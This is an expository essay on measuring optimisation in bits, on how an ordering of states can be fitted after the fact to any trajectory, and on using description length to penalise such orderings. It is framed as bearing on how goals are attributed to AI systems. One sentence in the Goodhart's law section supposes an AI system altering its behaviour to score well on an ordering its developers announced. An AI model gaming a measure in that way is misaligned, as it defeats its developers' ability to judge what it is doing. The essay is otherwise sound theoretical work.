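# Fitting goals to behaviour after the fact, and what it means for attributing goals to AI systems

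## Measuring optimisation as a rise in an ordering of states

In the theory of agency and artificial intelligence, an optimising system is one whose state tends to improve over time by some criterion. Examples include software that searches for the minimum of a function, natural selection, and a ball rolling to the bottom of a bowl. AI safety researchers study optimisation because the danger they see in powerful AI systems comes from their ability to push the world towards particular outcomes, but they have no agreed definition of it. *Defining optimization*, a research group's page on the problem, notes that people tend to feel they know an optimising system when they see one, but that a formal definition has proved hard to find.

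One long-standing proposal measures optimisation by ranking a system's possible states from worst to best, working out how likely each state would be if nothing were steering the system, and then checking how far up the ranking the system got. This gives a definite number whenever the ranking is known. Much of the difficulty in attributing goals to AI systems, or to anything else, arises when an observer has only the behaviour and must supply the ranking as well.

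### The basic terms

A *state* is a complete description of a system at one moment. For a robot tidying a room, this could be the position of the robot and of every object in the room at noon. A *trajectory* is the sequence of states the system passes through, such as those positions minute by minute from noon to one o'clock. An *ordering* ranks all the states from worst to best, with ties allowed, but doesn't specify how much better one state is than another. For example, states of the room could be ranked by how few objects are on the floor.

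An ordering must let an observer compare any two states, and it must be transitive: if b ranks above a and c ranks above b, then c ranks above a. Some processes don't fit any such ordering. In evolution, gene variant A can displace B, B can displace C, and C can displace A. No ordering can rank the population higher after every step of that cycle.

The *prior over states* gives each state the probability it would have without optimisation. In the robot example, the room might have a one in 2,048 chance of being tidy at one o'clock if the robot were still in its box.

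Three further terms describe agents, which are systems that choose actions. *Embedded Agency* (2019) describes a standard model of an agent, Marcus Hutter's AIXI, which repeatedly takes an action and receives an observation and a reward from the environment. Each action is a function of everything that came before it. A *policy* is a rule of this kind that gives an action, or probabilities of actions, for every situation, such as "pick up any object within reach, otherwise drive forward". A *reward function* assigns a number to each step of behaviour, and the numbers add up over time, as when the robot earns one point for each object it puts away. A *utility function* assigns a number to each outcome, such as 10 for a tidy room, 9 for a room with one sock on the floor and 0 for anything worse. An observer may describe an agent as maximising the expected value of that number.

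Utility functions carry more information than orderings, which matters when outcomes are uncertain. Alex Altair, a researcher in agent foundations (the mathematical study of what agents are), gave an example in the discussion beneath *Towards Measures of Optimisation* (2023). Five states rank A < B < C < D < E, and an agent in C can choose between two gambles: a 30% chance of B with a 70% chance of D, or a 40% chance of A with a 60% chance of E. The ordering doesn't determine which gamble is better, because either can be better under utilities that fit the ordering. If the states have utilities 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4, both gambles have an expected utility of 2.4. If E's utility is 5 instead, the second gamble is better, 3.0 to 2.4, and if it is 3.5, the first is better, 2.4 to 2.1.

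Even an agent's utility function is not unique. Multiplying every utility by a positive number, or adding a constant to all of them, changes none of the agent's choices between gambles, so only the ratios between differences in utility are meaningful.

### Yudkowsky's measure

The measure of optimisation in bits comes from Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. His *Optimization* (2008) starts from a Toyota Corolla, which contains roughly 10²⁹ atoms. Almost no arrangement of those atoms is a car, and most rearrangements of the air conditioner's parts would stop it working. The Corolla stands out because a driver would rank so few arrangements as highly. Improbability alone does not set it apart, since the exact arrangement of atoms in a heap of gravel is just as improbable.

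Calculating the amount of optimisation requires a measure on the space of states, which for a finite list can simply be a count. The share of the space that ranks at least as high as the actual outcome is the probability that a random draw would do at least as well. The base-2 logarithm of that probability's reciprocal is the number of *bits of optimisation*. An optimiser that exerts 20 bits hits a target that makes up about a millionth of the space, since 2²⁰ is 1,048,576.

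The measure does not describe how the system reached the outcome. Yudkowsky's chess example shows why that can be useful. Someone playing against Deep Blue, the IBM program that beat the world champion in 1997, can predict that the final position will be a win for Deep Blue without being able to predict its moves.

The measure also leaves out effort. Suppose the task is to print ten million binary digits so that no two neighbours match. Only two strings qualify, so success scores 9,999,999 bits, even though a few lines of code can do it. Printing ten million digits that play as a pleasant song scores lower because many more strings qualify, yet most people would call it the harder task. A commenter on Yudkowsky's essay made the related complaint that exhaustive search usually comes out as the best algorithm if time and resources don't count. Yudkowsky's answer was to divide by the resources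 used and to reserve the word "intelligence" for efficient optimisation. By that definition, natural selection is a powerful optimiser but not very intelligent, because it is inefficient.

A high score is also not enough to identify a particular optimiser, because it measures only how surprising the outcome would be if nothing were optimising. We also need to know how likely that optimiser was to produce the outcome. If it would always have scored at least 100 bits, a score of 10 bits counts against its presence, even though chance alone would do that well only once in 1,024 tries.

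### Absolute and relative optimisation

In 2023 Altair restated the measure for dynamical systems, which consist of a set of states and a rule that carries each state to the next. His version needs no agent and no preferences, only an ordering and a prior. Write p(y) for the prior probability of state y, and P(x) for the total prior probability of all states that rank at or above x. The *absolute optimisation* of a state is then

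Ω(x) = log₂ (1 / P(x)).

This is the bits of optimisation for state x. Because Altair thinks of optimisation as something that happens over time, he also defines the *relative optimisation* in moving from x to y, which is the difference between the two scores:

Ω(y | x) = Ω(y) − Ω(x) = log₂ (P(x) / P(y)).

For example, a system might have eight equally likely states, x0 to x7, ranked by index with x7 highest. All eight states rank at or above x0, seven rank at or above x1, and so on up to x7, where the only such state is x7 itself.

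| State | P(x) | Absolute optimisation (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| x0 | 8/8 | 0 |
| x1 | 7/8 | 0.19 |
| x2 | 6/8 | 0.42 |
| x3 | 5/8 | 0.68 |
| x4 | 4/8 | 1 |
| x5 | 3/8 | 1.42 |
| x6 | 2/8 | 2 |
| x7 | 1/8 | 3 |

A system that moves from x4 to x7 achieves 3 − 1 = 2 bits of relative optimisation. Moving back scores −2, and staying put scores 0. Each additional bit halves the probability of a state at least as high as the system's, so moving up one place adds more bits near the top. Climbing the four places from x0 to x4 gains one bit, as does climbing the single place from x6 to x7.

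Ties lower the score. Three fair coin flips also have eight equally likely results, but if they are ordered only by the number of heads, they fall into four groups. Three heads still scores 3 bits. Two heads scores 1 bit, because four of the eight results have two or more heads.

The scale depends on the prior. An ordering alone shows whether a trajectory is rising, as *Order-theoretic optimization* explains, but comparing how strongly two trajectories rise typically takes extra structure, such as a probability measure or a utility function. *Some Problems with Ordinal Optimization Frame* (2024) argues that when outcomes are uncertain, comparing two agents means averaging over what each might achieve, and an ordering has no values to average. Altair's bits can supply those values, but once added up over time they behave like a reward function, and the post questions whether the purely ordinal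 idea then contributes much. The post also points out that a system's score depends on when the observer measures it, since the system may climb to x7 and then slide back to x2. Altair's view, which the post records, is that only the quality of the latest state matters, so nobody needs to aggregate over the trajectory, though someone must still decide when the trajectory ends.

Coming second out of three intuitively deserves more credit when second is nearly as good as first, but the bit measure doesn't reflect this because it uses only ranks. *Towards Measures of Optimisation* tried using utilities instead, weighting each outcome by how far its utility exceeds that of the worst outcome, but rejected the resulting measure as too sensitive to the worst outcome. With three equally likely outcomes worth 0, 9 and 10, achieving the best one scores 0.93 bits. Adding an outcome worth −1,000 that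 has no chance of occurring raises that score to 1.58 bits.

### The two inputs

Both formulas need a prior and an ordering, and changing either one can change the score even when the system does exactly the same thing. With a uniform prior and x7 ranked best, the move from x4 to x7 scores 2 bits. If x7 instead had a prior probability of one half, with the other seven states sharing the rest equally, the same move would score about 0.5 bits. If the prior stayed uniform but the ordering were reversed, so that x0 was best, the move would score −0.68 bits.

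The choice of prior has drawn much criticism. In the discussion of *Towards Measures of Optimisation*, one commenter pointed out that getting a taco is easy in Berkeley and hard in a desert, so the prior has to reflect the surroundings. The commenter argued that finding the right prior is "the entire problem". Another worried that someone who knew everything about a system would find none of its results surprising, so nothing would count as an optimiser.

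The reply used the example of the tidying robot. If the room would be tidy without the robot only once in 2,048 times, a tidy room counts as 11 bits of optimisation, however well the observer understands the robot. An experimenter can make this comparison by setting up the same mess twice, once with the robot and once without. This seems right for a robot, which is easy to remove. It helps less with something like natural selection, which has no clear boundary, because whoever builds the baseline must already know what to remove.

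No experiment can settle which ordering to use. Yudkowsky and Nate Soares explain the difficulty by comparing prediction with steering in *More on Intelligence as Prediction and Steering*, part of the online supplement to their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Predictions can all be checked against the same reality, but steering has what they call a "giant, complicated free parameter", the destination. If Alice likes pepperoni pizza and hates pineapple, and Bob has the opposite tastes, a pineapple pizza on the table means that Alice failed and Bob succeeded, so nobody can grade either of them from the pizza alone.

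Yudkowsky suggested one case in which an observer might need to know less. Someone who found alien machinery wired with superconducting cables could recognise an excellent way of moving electricity without knowing what the electricity was for. But the observer still assumes an ordering, one that ranks cables by how well they carry current. That ordering is a safe guess because many different final goals would call for good cables, and it reveals little about which of those goals the aliens had.

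Often someone has stated the ordering. An engineer who trains a model writes down a loss function, a number that training pushes lower, and can rank the results by it. Altair's follow-up draft, *Detecting optimization* (2023), states that the target is an input and that the equations return a number for any ordering. That includes an ordering somebody draws up after watching the system, with the system's final state at the top. In 2008 the economist Robin Hanson had raised the general worry in a comment on Yudkowsky's essay: without a narrow enough prior on possible preferences, "we might explain any behavior as the optimization of some preferences". He added that this seemed to cause little trouble in practice. Yudkowsky replied that an attributed preference has to make some outcomes more surprising than others, an idea he tied to the length of the message needed to describe what happened.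 His reply offers a way to judge a proposed ordering, but it doesn't explain where an observer of an unfamiliar system would get one when nobody has stated it.

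## How an ordering can be fitted to any trajectory

When nobody has stated an ordering, an observer can always choose one after seeing the trajectory, so that the trajectory scores well on it. This is a *retrofitted ordering*. Making one requires no knowledge of how the system works, and the method applies as easily to a handful of gravel thrown on the floor as to a chess program.

### The construction

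Suppose the system with eight equally likely states, x0 to x7, passes through x3, x0, x5 and x2. On the original ordering, which ranks the states by index, this path wanders up and down and ends slightly lower than it began. The observer can replace that ordering as follows:

1. Rank the last state visited, x2, above every other state.
2. Rank the first state visited, x3, below every other state.
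3. Rank the remaining visited states in the order of the visits, so that x5 is above x0.
4. Put the states that the system never visited anywhere between the bottom and the top.

One resulting ordering, from lowest to highest, is x3, x1, x4, x6, x7, x0, x5, x2. The table gives the absolute optimisation of each visited state on both orderings.

| State visited | Original ordering (bits) | Retrofitted ordering (bits) |
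|---|---|---|
| x3 | 0.68 | 0 |
| x0 | 0 | 1.42 |
| x5 | 1.42 | 2 |
| x2 | 0.42 | 3 |
| Change from start to end | −0.26 | +3 |

A move among eight equally likely states can score at most three bits, and the path now rises at every step. *Order-theoretic optimization* describes optimisation using two orderings, one of states and one of moments in time. The test is whether a trajectory climbs the first as it moves along the second. The construction copies the time ordering onto the states, so the two must agree.

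The fourth instruction leaves many orderings open. The six states between x3 and x2 can be arranged in 720 orders, and half of those put x5 above x0, so 360 orderings without ties fit this path perfectly. Half of the 360 rank x7 above x1, and the other half rank it below. An observer who claims to have found the system's target this way still can't tell which of those two states it would move towards.

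Most of the detail is also unnecessary for the score, which depends only on the two ends of the path. An ordering that puts x2 at the top and ties the other seven states at the bottom also gives 3 bits. In general, a state that stands alone at the top scores log₂ (1/p), where p is its prior probability, so the highest retrofitted scores go to the outcomes that were least likely beforehand. Any outcome becomes unlikely if the observer describes it in enough detail. In Yudkowsky's comparison of the Corolla with a heap of gravel, the heap outscores the car if the observer ranks the heap's exact arrangement above all others, because the car's score is based on the combined probability of every arrangement that a driver would like at least as much.

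In a continuous state space the score has no upper limit. Suppose a needle can stop anywhere on a dial from 0 to 1, with a uniform prior. If higher readings are better and the needle stops at 0.75, a quarter of the prior probability lies at or above that point, which gives 2 bits. A retrofitted ordering puts the exact stopping point alone at the top. The prior probability of any exact point is zero, so the formula divides by zero and the score is infinite. Real instruments round their readings, which makes the score finite but hardly more useful, because it then depends on the instrument's precision. Reading the dial to two decimal places allows about a hundred possible readings and a score of 6.6 bits, while reading it to six places allows a score of 19.9 bits.

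Altair discussed outcomes of probability zero in the comments on his *Draft*, which sets out the formulas. He replied that on an ordinary ordering of the numbers from 0 to 1, every result has a finite score except the single best one. An infinite score seemed right to him for that result, since landing on exactly that number would be infinitely surprising. That is reasonable if somebody named the number beforehand, but a retrofitted ordering ranks whatever number the needle stops at as the best, so that number gets an infinite score too.

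### Where the construction fails

If a path returns to an earlier state, no ordering of the states can make it rise at every step. If a system goes from x3 to x0 and back to x3, the first step requires x0 to rank above x3 and the second requires the reverse. In a longer loop, as in the cycle of gene variants, rising at every step would require a state to rank above itself. The observer could tie all the states in the loop, but then the path would be flat and score zero.

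This limit affects the step-by-step claim more than it affects the score. The path x3, x0, x5, x0, x2 passes through x0 twice, so it must move down the ordering at some step, but it can still score 3 bits from start to end under a retrofitted ordering. Only a path that finishes where it began, such as that of a table that stands in the same place all day, scores zero on every ordering. An observer can give the table's position as high an absolute score as they like, but its relative optimisation is always zero.

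Loops are common. A system with eight states, each of which determines the next, must repeat a state within nine observations, and from then on it goes round the same loop for ever (or stays put, if the loop has only one state). Alex Flint's *The ground of optimization* (2020), which defines optimising systems by their tendency to reach a small set of states even when disturbed, gives a satellite in orbit as an example of a stable loop. Yudkowsky's *Optimization* does not count the gene variants' cycle as optimisation unless the states along the way are themselves valuable.

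One of his commenters pointed out that a loop in behaviour need not reflect a loop in preferences. A prisoner whose jailer offers food, water or a good book every few hours won't choose the same thing each time. These choices seem contradictory when the description of the prisoner's state leaves out hunger and thirst. Once the description includes them, choosing food when hungry and a book when full fits a single ordering.

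That repair is legitimate, but a similar change lets the observer fit an ordering to any path. Instead of ranking x3 and x0, the observer can rank "x3 at noon", "x0 at one o'clock" and "x3 at two o'clock". No time-stamped state occurs twice, so the construction works again, and even an orbiting satellite can keep moving up the ordering for ever. Ranking whole histories has the same effect, because each history is longer than the one before. Utility functions over histories raise the same difficulty for agents, since for any sequence of choices there is one that fits.

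Another weakness of the construction appears if the observer keeps watching. An ordering with the latest state alone at the top leaves the system no better state to move to. After the third observation in the example, the retrofitted ordering would have had x5 at the top. The move to x2 would then have lost at least 1 bit, wherever the observer had put x2, and the observer would have needed a new ordering. *Defining optimization* notes that optimisation can only be temporary in ergodic systems, whose trajectories eventually spread out over the whole state space. An ordering fitted to a short stretch of such a trajectory works because of when the observer stopped watching.

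### Choosing the ordering before or after

If the observer instead fixes the ordering in advance, a high score is unlikely to arise by chance. When nothing is steering the system and its final state is drawn at random from the prior, the probability that this state scores k bits or more is at most 2⁻ᵏ.

The proof is short for a finite list of states. A state scores at least k bits exactly when the states ranked at or above it have a total prior probability of at most 2⁻ᵏ. Let m be the lowest-ranked state that meets this condition. Every state above m also meets it, so the states scoring at least k bits are m and all those ranked at or above it. Because m meets the condition, their total probability is at most 2⁻ᵏ. In the original ordering of the eight states, for example, only x6 and x7 score 2 bits or more, and their total prior probability is a quarter.

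The bound makes the score resemble a p-value, which is the probability of getting a result at least as extreme as the one observed by chance alone. A commenter on Yudkowsky's second essay on the subject, *Measuring Optimization Power* (2008), made this comparison and also gave the example of an optimiser that always scores at least 100 bits. The bound still gives an observer some protection against mistaking luck for optimisation, since a score of 20 bits on an ordering fixed in advance would almost never occur by chance.

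This protection is lost if the observer chooses the ordering after seeing the outcome. With eight equally likely states, a chance outcome gets the maximum score of 3 bits with probability 1/8 if the ordering has no ties and was fixed beforehand, and with probability 1 if the ordering was fitted to the outcome. With 30 flips of a fair coin, the maximum score is 30 bits, and the probability of reaching it by chance is about one in a billion on an ordering fixed beforehand but still 1 on a fitted one.

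In an intermediate case, an observer writes down N orderings in advance and reports whichever gives the best score. The probability that at least one of them gives a chance outcome a score of k bits or more is at most N × 2⁻ᵏ, so the fair correction is to deduct log₂ N bits. For the best of 1,024 orderings, the deduction is 10 bits. In the eight-state system, eight orderings, each with a different state at the top, guarantee a score of 3 bits. The deduction is also 3 bits, so the corrected score is zero.

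An ordering fitted to one run is also fixed in advance of the next. Yudkowsky recommended something similar, using part of the evidence to infer what a mind prefers, using those preferences to infer how powerful it is, and then testing both conclusions on what happens later. Suppose the observer sees the system finish in x2, writes down an ordering with x2 at the top, and runs the system five more times from scratch. If all five runs finish in x2, the probability of that result by chance is 1 in 32,768, or 15 bits. The first run doesn't count towards that figure because the observer used it to choose the ordering. The other five are good evidence that something brings the system to x2, though a ball that rolls to the bottom of a bowl every time would pass the same test.

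### The comparison with Goodhart's law

Goodhart's law is usually stated as the rule that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. If a school's funding depends on its exam results, teachers may drill pupils on past papers, which raises the results without improving the pupils' understanding.

Bits of optimisation have a similar problem. A high score is informative if the ordering is chosen independently of the outcome, because few outcomes would then score highly. But if the observer picks the ordering that maximises the score after seeing the outcome, every outcome gets the maximum score. A participant in the discussion of *Towards Measures of Optimisation* noticed this problem when considering a ball that rolls downhill and gets stuck in a large hole twice as often as in a medium one. Those frequencies could be used to assign each hole a utility, but the participant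 admitted that measuring a system's optimisation with utilities derived from its typical behaviour would be "a bit circular".

The teachers change their behaviour to suit a fixed exam, whereas in retrofitting the observer changes the measure to suit behaviour that has already happened. A closer parallel is a marksman who fires at a barn and then paints a target round the bullet hole.

The remedies therefore differ. A school inspector can make drilling less rewarding by keeping the exam questions secret or testing the pupils on something else. Neither would help against retrofitting, since the system isn't responding to the measure. Restricting the observer does help, for example by requiring them to name the ordering before the run or accept a deduction for choosing it late. Those restrictions would not prevent an AI system from altering its behaviour to score well on an ordering its developers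 had announced, which would be a case of Goodhart's law proper.

### How seriously researchers have taken the problem

Nobody in the debate disputes that an ordering can be fitted to any trajectory. People disagree about how much this weakens the idea of optimisation, and have seen it as anything from a mild curiosity to a reason to abandon orderings.

Hanson, who raised the worry in 2008, was more intrigued than alarmed by it. Yudkowsky argued that it causes little trouble in practice because most things that people usefully describe as optimisers keep the same preferences for longer than it takes to observe them repeatedly, and things of the same kind, such as humans, often have similar preferences. He thought expecting preferences to be stable would be enough even for aliens or evolution. Another commenter was less comfortable, arguing that people's models of what intelligent beings should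 want come from their own preferences. The commenter wrote that with alien or artificial minds, it becomes important to justify any limit on the preferences considered.

This objection has some force. If a system is stable, an observer can learn from repeated runs, as in the example of x2, but those runs don't show how the system ranks states it never visits. With humans, the observer can infer those rankings from similar people. That inference is much less certain to work for a new kind of machine.

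A month later Yudkowsky raised the worry himself in *Measuring Optimization Power*. If 30 coin flips produce a random-looking string, he asked, how does anyone know that a mind didn't want exactly that string? He answered with the same message-length test he had given Hanson.

Flint took the problem more seriously. In the discussion of his 2020 essay, he gave it as a reason for defining optimising systems by a set of target states instead of an ordering, because any system would qualify under some ordering. He thought requiring the ordering to have a compact description might work, but considered that solution shaky. Another participant replied that target sets have the same weakness, because an observer can always declare that wherever the system ended up was the target. Flint answered that the target set has to be small and the system has to return to it after a disturbance, which most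 systems don't do.

Altair called the problem a paradox and thought no one should accept his framework until it had an answer. He believed he had found one in probability theory: count an ordering's complexity against it. In the comments on his *Draft*, he said the problem was important to address but "a solved problem". Dovetail, the research group that publishes *Defining optimization*, takes a similar position. It lists "trivial optimization targets" among the difficult cases for any definition, but doesn't consider them a serious challenge and expects a good definition to resolve them.

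Altair had worked out less of the answer than "solved" suggests. His follow-up, *Draft: Inferring minimizers*, sets out to apply the complexity argument to actual trajectories, beginning with what he considers the easy case. He notes that orderings of infinitely many states can have different shapes. For instance, the integers have no least element in their usual order, but 0 is the least when they are ranked by absolute value. The draft then divides orderings into those with a least element and those without, and ends before giving any procedure for deriving an ordering from a trajectory.

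## Counting the complexity of an ordering against it

To address the problem of retrofitted orderings, Altair proposes that an observer who attributes an ordering to a system should also have to describe it. "The fewer objects on the floor, the better" is a short description. An ordering that puts one exact arrangement of gravel at the top takes as long to describe as the arrangement itself. If a longer description lowers the score, an ordering fitted to the gravel may gain nothing.

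### The message-length test

Yudkowsky proposed a test of this kind in *Optimization*. In the test, one person sends another a message about what a system did. The sender can report the observations directly, or can first state what the system wants and how powerful it is, and use that to shorten the report. Attributing a goal is justified only if the whole message, including the statement of the goal, is shorter than the direct report. He based the test on minimum message length, a formal version of Occam's razor.

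Suppose a system has N equally likely states. Picking out one of them takes log₂ N bits, because each bit halves the number of candidates. If the sender first states a goal, as an ordering of the states, and adds that the system achieved at least k bits of optimisation on it, at most N/2ᵏ states remain. Picking out the right one then takes only log₂ N − k bits, a saving of k bits. But if stating the ordering and the value of k takes L bits, the whole message is log₂ N − k + L bits long, so stating the goal shortens the message only when k is greater than L.

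A retrofitted ordering puts the final state alone at the top, so it saves log₂ N bits, the most that any ordering can. But the sender has to name that state, which also takes log₂ N bits and cancels the saving. In the eight-state system, an ordering with x2 at the top saves 3 bits, and naming x2 takes 3 bits. The message ends up slightly longer, because the sender must also say that the system has a goal. Specifying a separate rank for each of the eight states takes even more, 15.3 bits, because there are 40,320 such rankings.

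The score and the description length cancel even when states aren't equally likely. *Introduction to abstract entropy*, a primer by Altair, defines the entropy of a state as the number of bits needed to distinguish it from all the others, given an agreed way of describing them. The most efficient way of describing them uses about log₂ (1/p) bits for a state with prior probability p. A state alone at the top of an ordering also scores log₂ (1/p) bits, so the two still cancel. Similarly, a reading of the needle on the dial to six decimal places scored 19.9 bits and takes 19.9 bits to write down. The exact stopping point had an infinite score, and writing it down would take infinitely many digits.

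Repeated runs change the result because a sender who attributes a goal names the target only once. If six runs of the eight-state system all finish in x2, reporting each final state takes 18 bits. Attributing the goal takes 3 bits to name x2 and a few more to say that the system always gets there.

### Thirty coin flips

A direct report of Yudkowsky's random-looking string of 30 coin flips takes 30 bits. A sender who claims that a mind wanted exactly this string still needs 30 bits to specify it, plus more to describe the mind, so the message gets longer.

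The sender can describe thirty heads in a row in far fewer than 30 bits by just saying "all heads". If the two people have agreed on a list of 32 simple patterns that includes this one, pointing to it takes 5 bits, plus a few more to indicate that the message refers to the list.

However, a shorter message is only evidence of a pattern, and a pattern need not come from a goal. "The coin always comes up heads" is at least as short as "the coin wants to come up heads and always succeeds". Yudkowsky therefore added a second requirement, that no better description leaves out optimisation. He thought that explaining a system by its goals is better than explaining it mechanically when an observer can predict a narrow final outcome but not the steps that lead to it, as with Deep Blue. The test therefore depends on the observer. A mind that could model a human brain as a machine might not need to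 explain humans by their goals, although most people find such explanations indispensable. The philosopher Daniel Dennett calls this way of predicting behaviour the intentional stance.

### Altair's Bayesian version

Altair works through a similar example with probabilities. An observer sees a coin land heads 20 times in a row and concludes that it isn't fair, even though a fair coin is just as likely to produce 20 heads as any other string of 20. Altair attributes this to the other hypotheses the observer already has in mind. Altair doesn't think he has ever seen an unfair coin in real life, so he gives a fair coin a prior probability of 0.999 and a coin that always lands heads a prior of 0.0001. The remaining 0.0009 covers everything else, such as a coin that lands heads 90% of the time, though the table assigns all of it to that coin.

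| Hypothesis | Prior | Probability of 20 heads | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fair coin | 0.999 | 1/1,048,576 | 0.00000095 |
| Always heads | 0.0001 | 1 | 0.0001 |
| Heads 90% of the time | 0.0009 | 0.12 | 0.00011 |

By Bayes' theorem, the odds between two hypotheses after the flips are the ratio of their products. The fair coin started out about 10,000 times as probable as the always-heads coin, but the always-heads coin is now about 105 times as probable as the fair coin. It becomes the more probable of the two after 14 heads in a row. The third row shows that the 90% coin is now about as probable as the always-heads coin, so twenty heads are strong evidence against a fair coin but weak evidence about which fault the coin has.

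For a random-looking string, the observer could also imagine a coin built to produce exactly that string. Altair replies that the prior for such a coin must be small enough to compensate for its perfect prediction. Suppose the observer spreads the 0.0001 prior for "some fixed string" evenly over all 1,048,576 strings of 20 flips, so that each string has a prior of about one in ten billion. The coin that matches the observed string predicts it 1,048,576 times better than the fair coin does, a difference of 20 bits, but its prior is smaller than 0.0001 by the same factor. The odds of that coin against the fair coin are therefore 0.0001 to 0.999, or about 1 to 10,000, the same as the odds of "some fixed string" against "fair" before the flips.

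Spreading the prior evenly over all fixed strings would also have left the odds at 1 to 10,000 after 20 heads. Altair's observer concludes that the coin isn't fair only because "always heads" had a much higher prior than any other fixed string. With coins, experience can justify that preference, since people know that two-headed coins exist. The observer has no such experience with an unfamiliar system, so Altair needs another reason to give some targets higher priors than others.

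### From patterns to programs

He finds it in *Kolmogorov complexity*, the length of the shortest computer program that produces a given string. A million heads have low complexity because a short loop prints them. The first million binary digits of pi also have low complexity, though few people would recognise them. Most strings have no description much shorter than themselves. Altair proposes taking all programs as the hypotheses and giving longer programs lower priors.

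Bauwens, Kozachinskiy and Shen (2025) apply the same idea to statistical evidence in *All Kolmogorov complexity functions are optimal, but are some more optimal?* If 1,000 supposedly fair flips all land tails, the result has probability 2⁻¹⁰⁰⁰, but so does every other result, and they argue that classical probability theory can't explain why only the all-tails result looks suspicious. They answer that a coin's fairness becomes doubtful when a *simple* improbable event happens. To get an effective p-value, they multiply the event's probability by 2 to the power of its complexity. An event with complexity 100 and probability 2⁻¹⁰⁰⁰ has an effective p-value of 2⁻⁹⁰⁰. One with complexity 1,000 and probability 2⁻²⁰⁰⁰ is more convincing evidence, at 2⁻¹⁰⁰⁰, because its much lower probability outweighs its greater complexity.

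The formula can be adapted to orderings. An observer who reports the best of N orderings has to deduct log₂ N bits. An observer who may choose any ordering R that a program can specify should deduct K(R), the length in bits of the shortest program that specifies it. If the programming language is one in which no complete program is the beginning of another, the values of 2⁻ᴷ⁽ᴿ⁾ for all orderings add up to at most 1. For any one ordering, the probability that a chance outcome scores K(R) + k bits or more is at most 2⁻ᴷ⁽ᴿ⁾ × 2⁻ᵏ, so the probability that this happens for at least one ordering is at most 2⁻ᵏ. The observer can therefore choose the ordering after seeing the outcome, and the probability of getting a corrected score of 10 bits or more by chance will still be at most 1 in 1,024.

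Altair mostly applies Kolmogorov complexity to the state that a system reaches, rather than to the ordering. The two uses are related, because a state that scores highly on a simple ordering must be compressible. We can describe it by giving the ordering and then identifying it among the few states that rank at least as high. Dingle and Hutter (2026) provide some theoretical support, arguing that under certain conditions the extreme points of an optimisation problem are more likely to have low complexity.

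Altair also gives a physical reason to expect simple orderings. An optimiser that stores its target inside itself is only part of the system it is optimising, so the stored target must be much smaller than a description of the whole system. This argument works well for a rocket with a guidance computer. It doesn't apply to a ball in a bowl, which stores no target, though ordering the ball's positions by height is also simple.

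### The choice of language

The length of a description depends on the language, and a suitable language can make any ordering simple. The standard example is "grue", a word invented by the philosopher Nelson Goodman. An object is grue if it is green and someone examines it before a certain date, or if it is blue and no one examines it before then. Every emerald examined so far is both green and grue, but "all emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue" imply different colours for emeralds first examined after the date. "Grue" seems more complicated because its definition mentions a date, but someone whose basic words were "grue" and its counterpart "bleen" would have to mention a date to define "green".

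Orderings have the same problem. If a robot has tidied the room every day, its behaviour fits both an ordering that always ranks tidy rooms highest and one that ranks tidy rooms highest until 2030 and untidy rooms highest after that. The second takes longer to state in English, but a language could have a single word for it.

Programming languages are just as easy to rig. Suppose that in a new language, the one-bit program 0 prints a chosen string of 30 flips, and any program that starts with 1 runs the rest of its code in the old language. The chosen string then has a complexity of one bit, and the shortest program for every other string is only one bit longer than before. *Towards a stable definition of Kolmogorov-Chaitin complexity* (2008) describes a similar construction and concludes that the complexity of any fixed string can be "arbitrarily made up".

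One reply is that an observer who designs the language after seeing the flips only hides the complexity, because the receiver needs a definition of the new language, and that definition contains the 30-bit string. The observer can avoid this by fixing the language in advance, just as an observer can fix an ordering in advance.

People who chose different languages beforehand can still honestly disagree. The standard reply is the *invariance theorem*. For any two general-purpose languages, there is a constant c such that no string's complexity differs between them by more than c bits. The proof uses an interpreter, a program written in one language that runs programs written in the other. Someone with a short Lisp program can send it to a Python user along with a Lisp interpreter written in Python. The interpreter may be long, but its length doesn't depend on the program. *Lecture Notes on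 Algorithmic Information Theory* (2025) uses these two languages to illustrate the theorem.

How much this helps depends on the size of the constant. Andrei Kolmogorov, after whom the measure is named, thought that reasonable languages would differ by hundreds of bits, not tens of thousands, and a difference of hundreds hardly matters for a text as long as *War and Peace*. His student Leonid Levin hoped for several tens of bits in the best case because, as Bauwens and colleagues recount, complexity often appears in an exponent, as it does in the effective p-value. Their own rough guess is 10,000 to 100,000 bits, based on the several kilobytes that an interpreter for a language like Pascal took up on early home computers.

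Even Levin's figure is too large for the coin examples, where the strings have only 20 or 30 bits. *LT^2C^2* (2013), which studies descriptions of short sequences, calls the choice of machine a "fundamental problem" at that length. The argument about 30 heads therefore relies on a shared sense of which patterns are simple, which the invariance theorem does not supply. For a record of billions of bits, such as a detailed log of a robot's movements, even 100,000 bits is a small correction. If one language compresses such a record to half its length, every other general-purpose language can compress it almost as much.

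The theorem is much less useful for deciding *which* goal a system has. Suppose two goals predict a long record equally well, as the two orderings for the tidying robot do until 2030. The two messages then differ in length only as much as the descriptions of the goals do, perhaps by a few dozen bits. A change of language can reverse a difference that small, however long the record is. Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann reach a related negative conclusion in *Occam’s razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (2017).

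### Finding the shortest description

Even with an agreed language, no general method can find the shortest program for a string. Searching every program of fewer than 30 bits would mean running about a billion of them to see which print the string, but some would run for ever, and no general procedure can distinguish those from programs that are merely slow. *Complexity Measures*, an online essay, traces the difficulty to this problem, known as the halting problem. Bauwens and colleagues point out that no computable function even approximates the true complexity to within a fixed distance.

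For many purposes, an observer needs only an upper limit on an ordering's Kolmogorov complexity, and the length of any program that specifies the ordering provides one. Deducting the length of the shortest description found so far may make the corrected score too low, but never too high, so the bound on chance results still holds. *Complexity Measures* jokes that discussions of complexity solemnly bring out Kolmogorov's definition and then put it away as useless for any practical application, but that goes too far here.

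Finding a short description can therefore establish that a system's behaviour has a pattern, but failing to find one doesn't show that no pattern exists. Someone who didn't recognise the digits of pi would think a machine that printed them was producing random digits. An observer can likewise conclude that a system has no simple target when it has one that nobody has thought of.

*LT^2C^2* uses a restricted language designed to make complexity computable, but such a language misses any pattern it can't express. Bauwens and colleagues suggest that large language models could provide rough probabilities for descriptions, since their training has exposed them to so much of what people write about. People would still have to agree on a model and its training data. An advantage of this suggestion is that an advance prediction of an event should make the event simpler to describe, because the description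 can refer briefly to something already written down. Fixing an ordering beforehand and counting its complexity against it would then be two versions of one rule.

Yudkowsky accepts that nobody can calculate exact bits of optimisation for most real problems. He compares the measure to Bayesian updating over all hypotheses, which is also impossible in practice but gives a standard for judging approximate methods.

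### Surprise compared with likelihood

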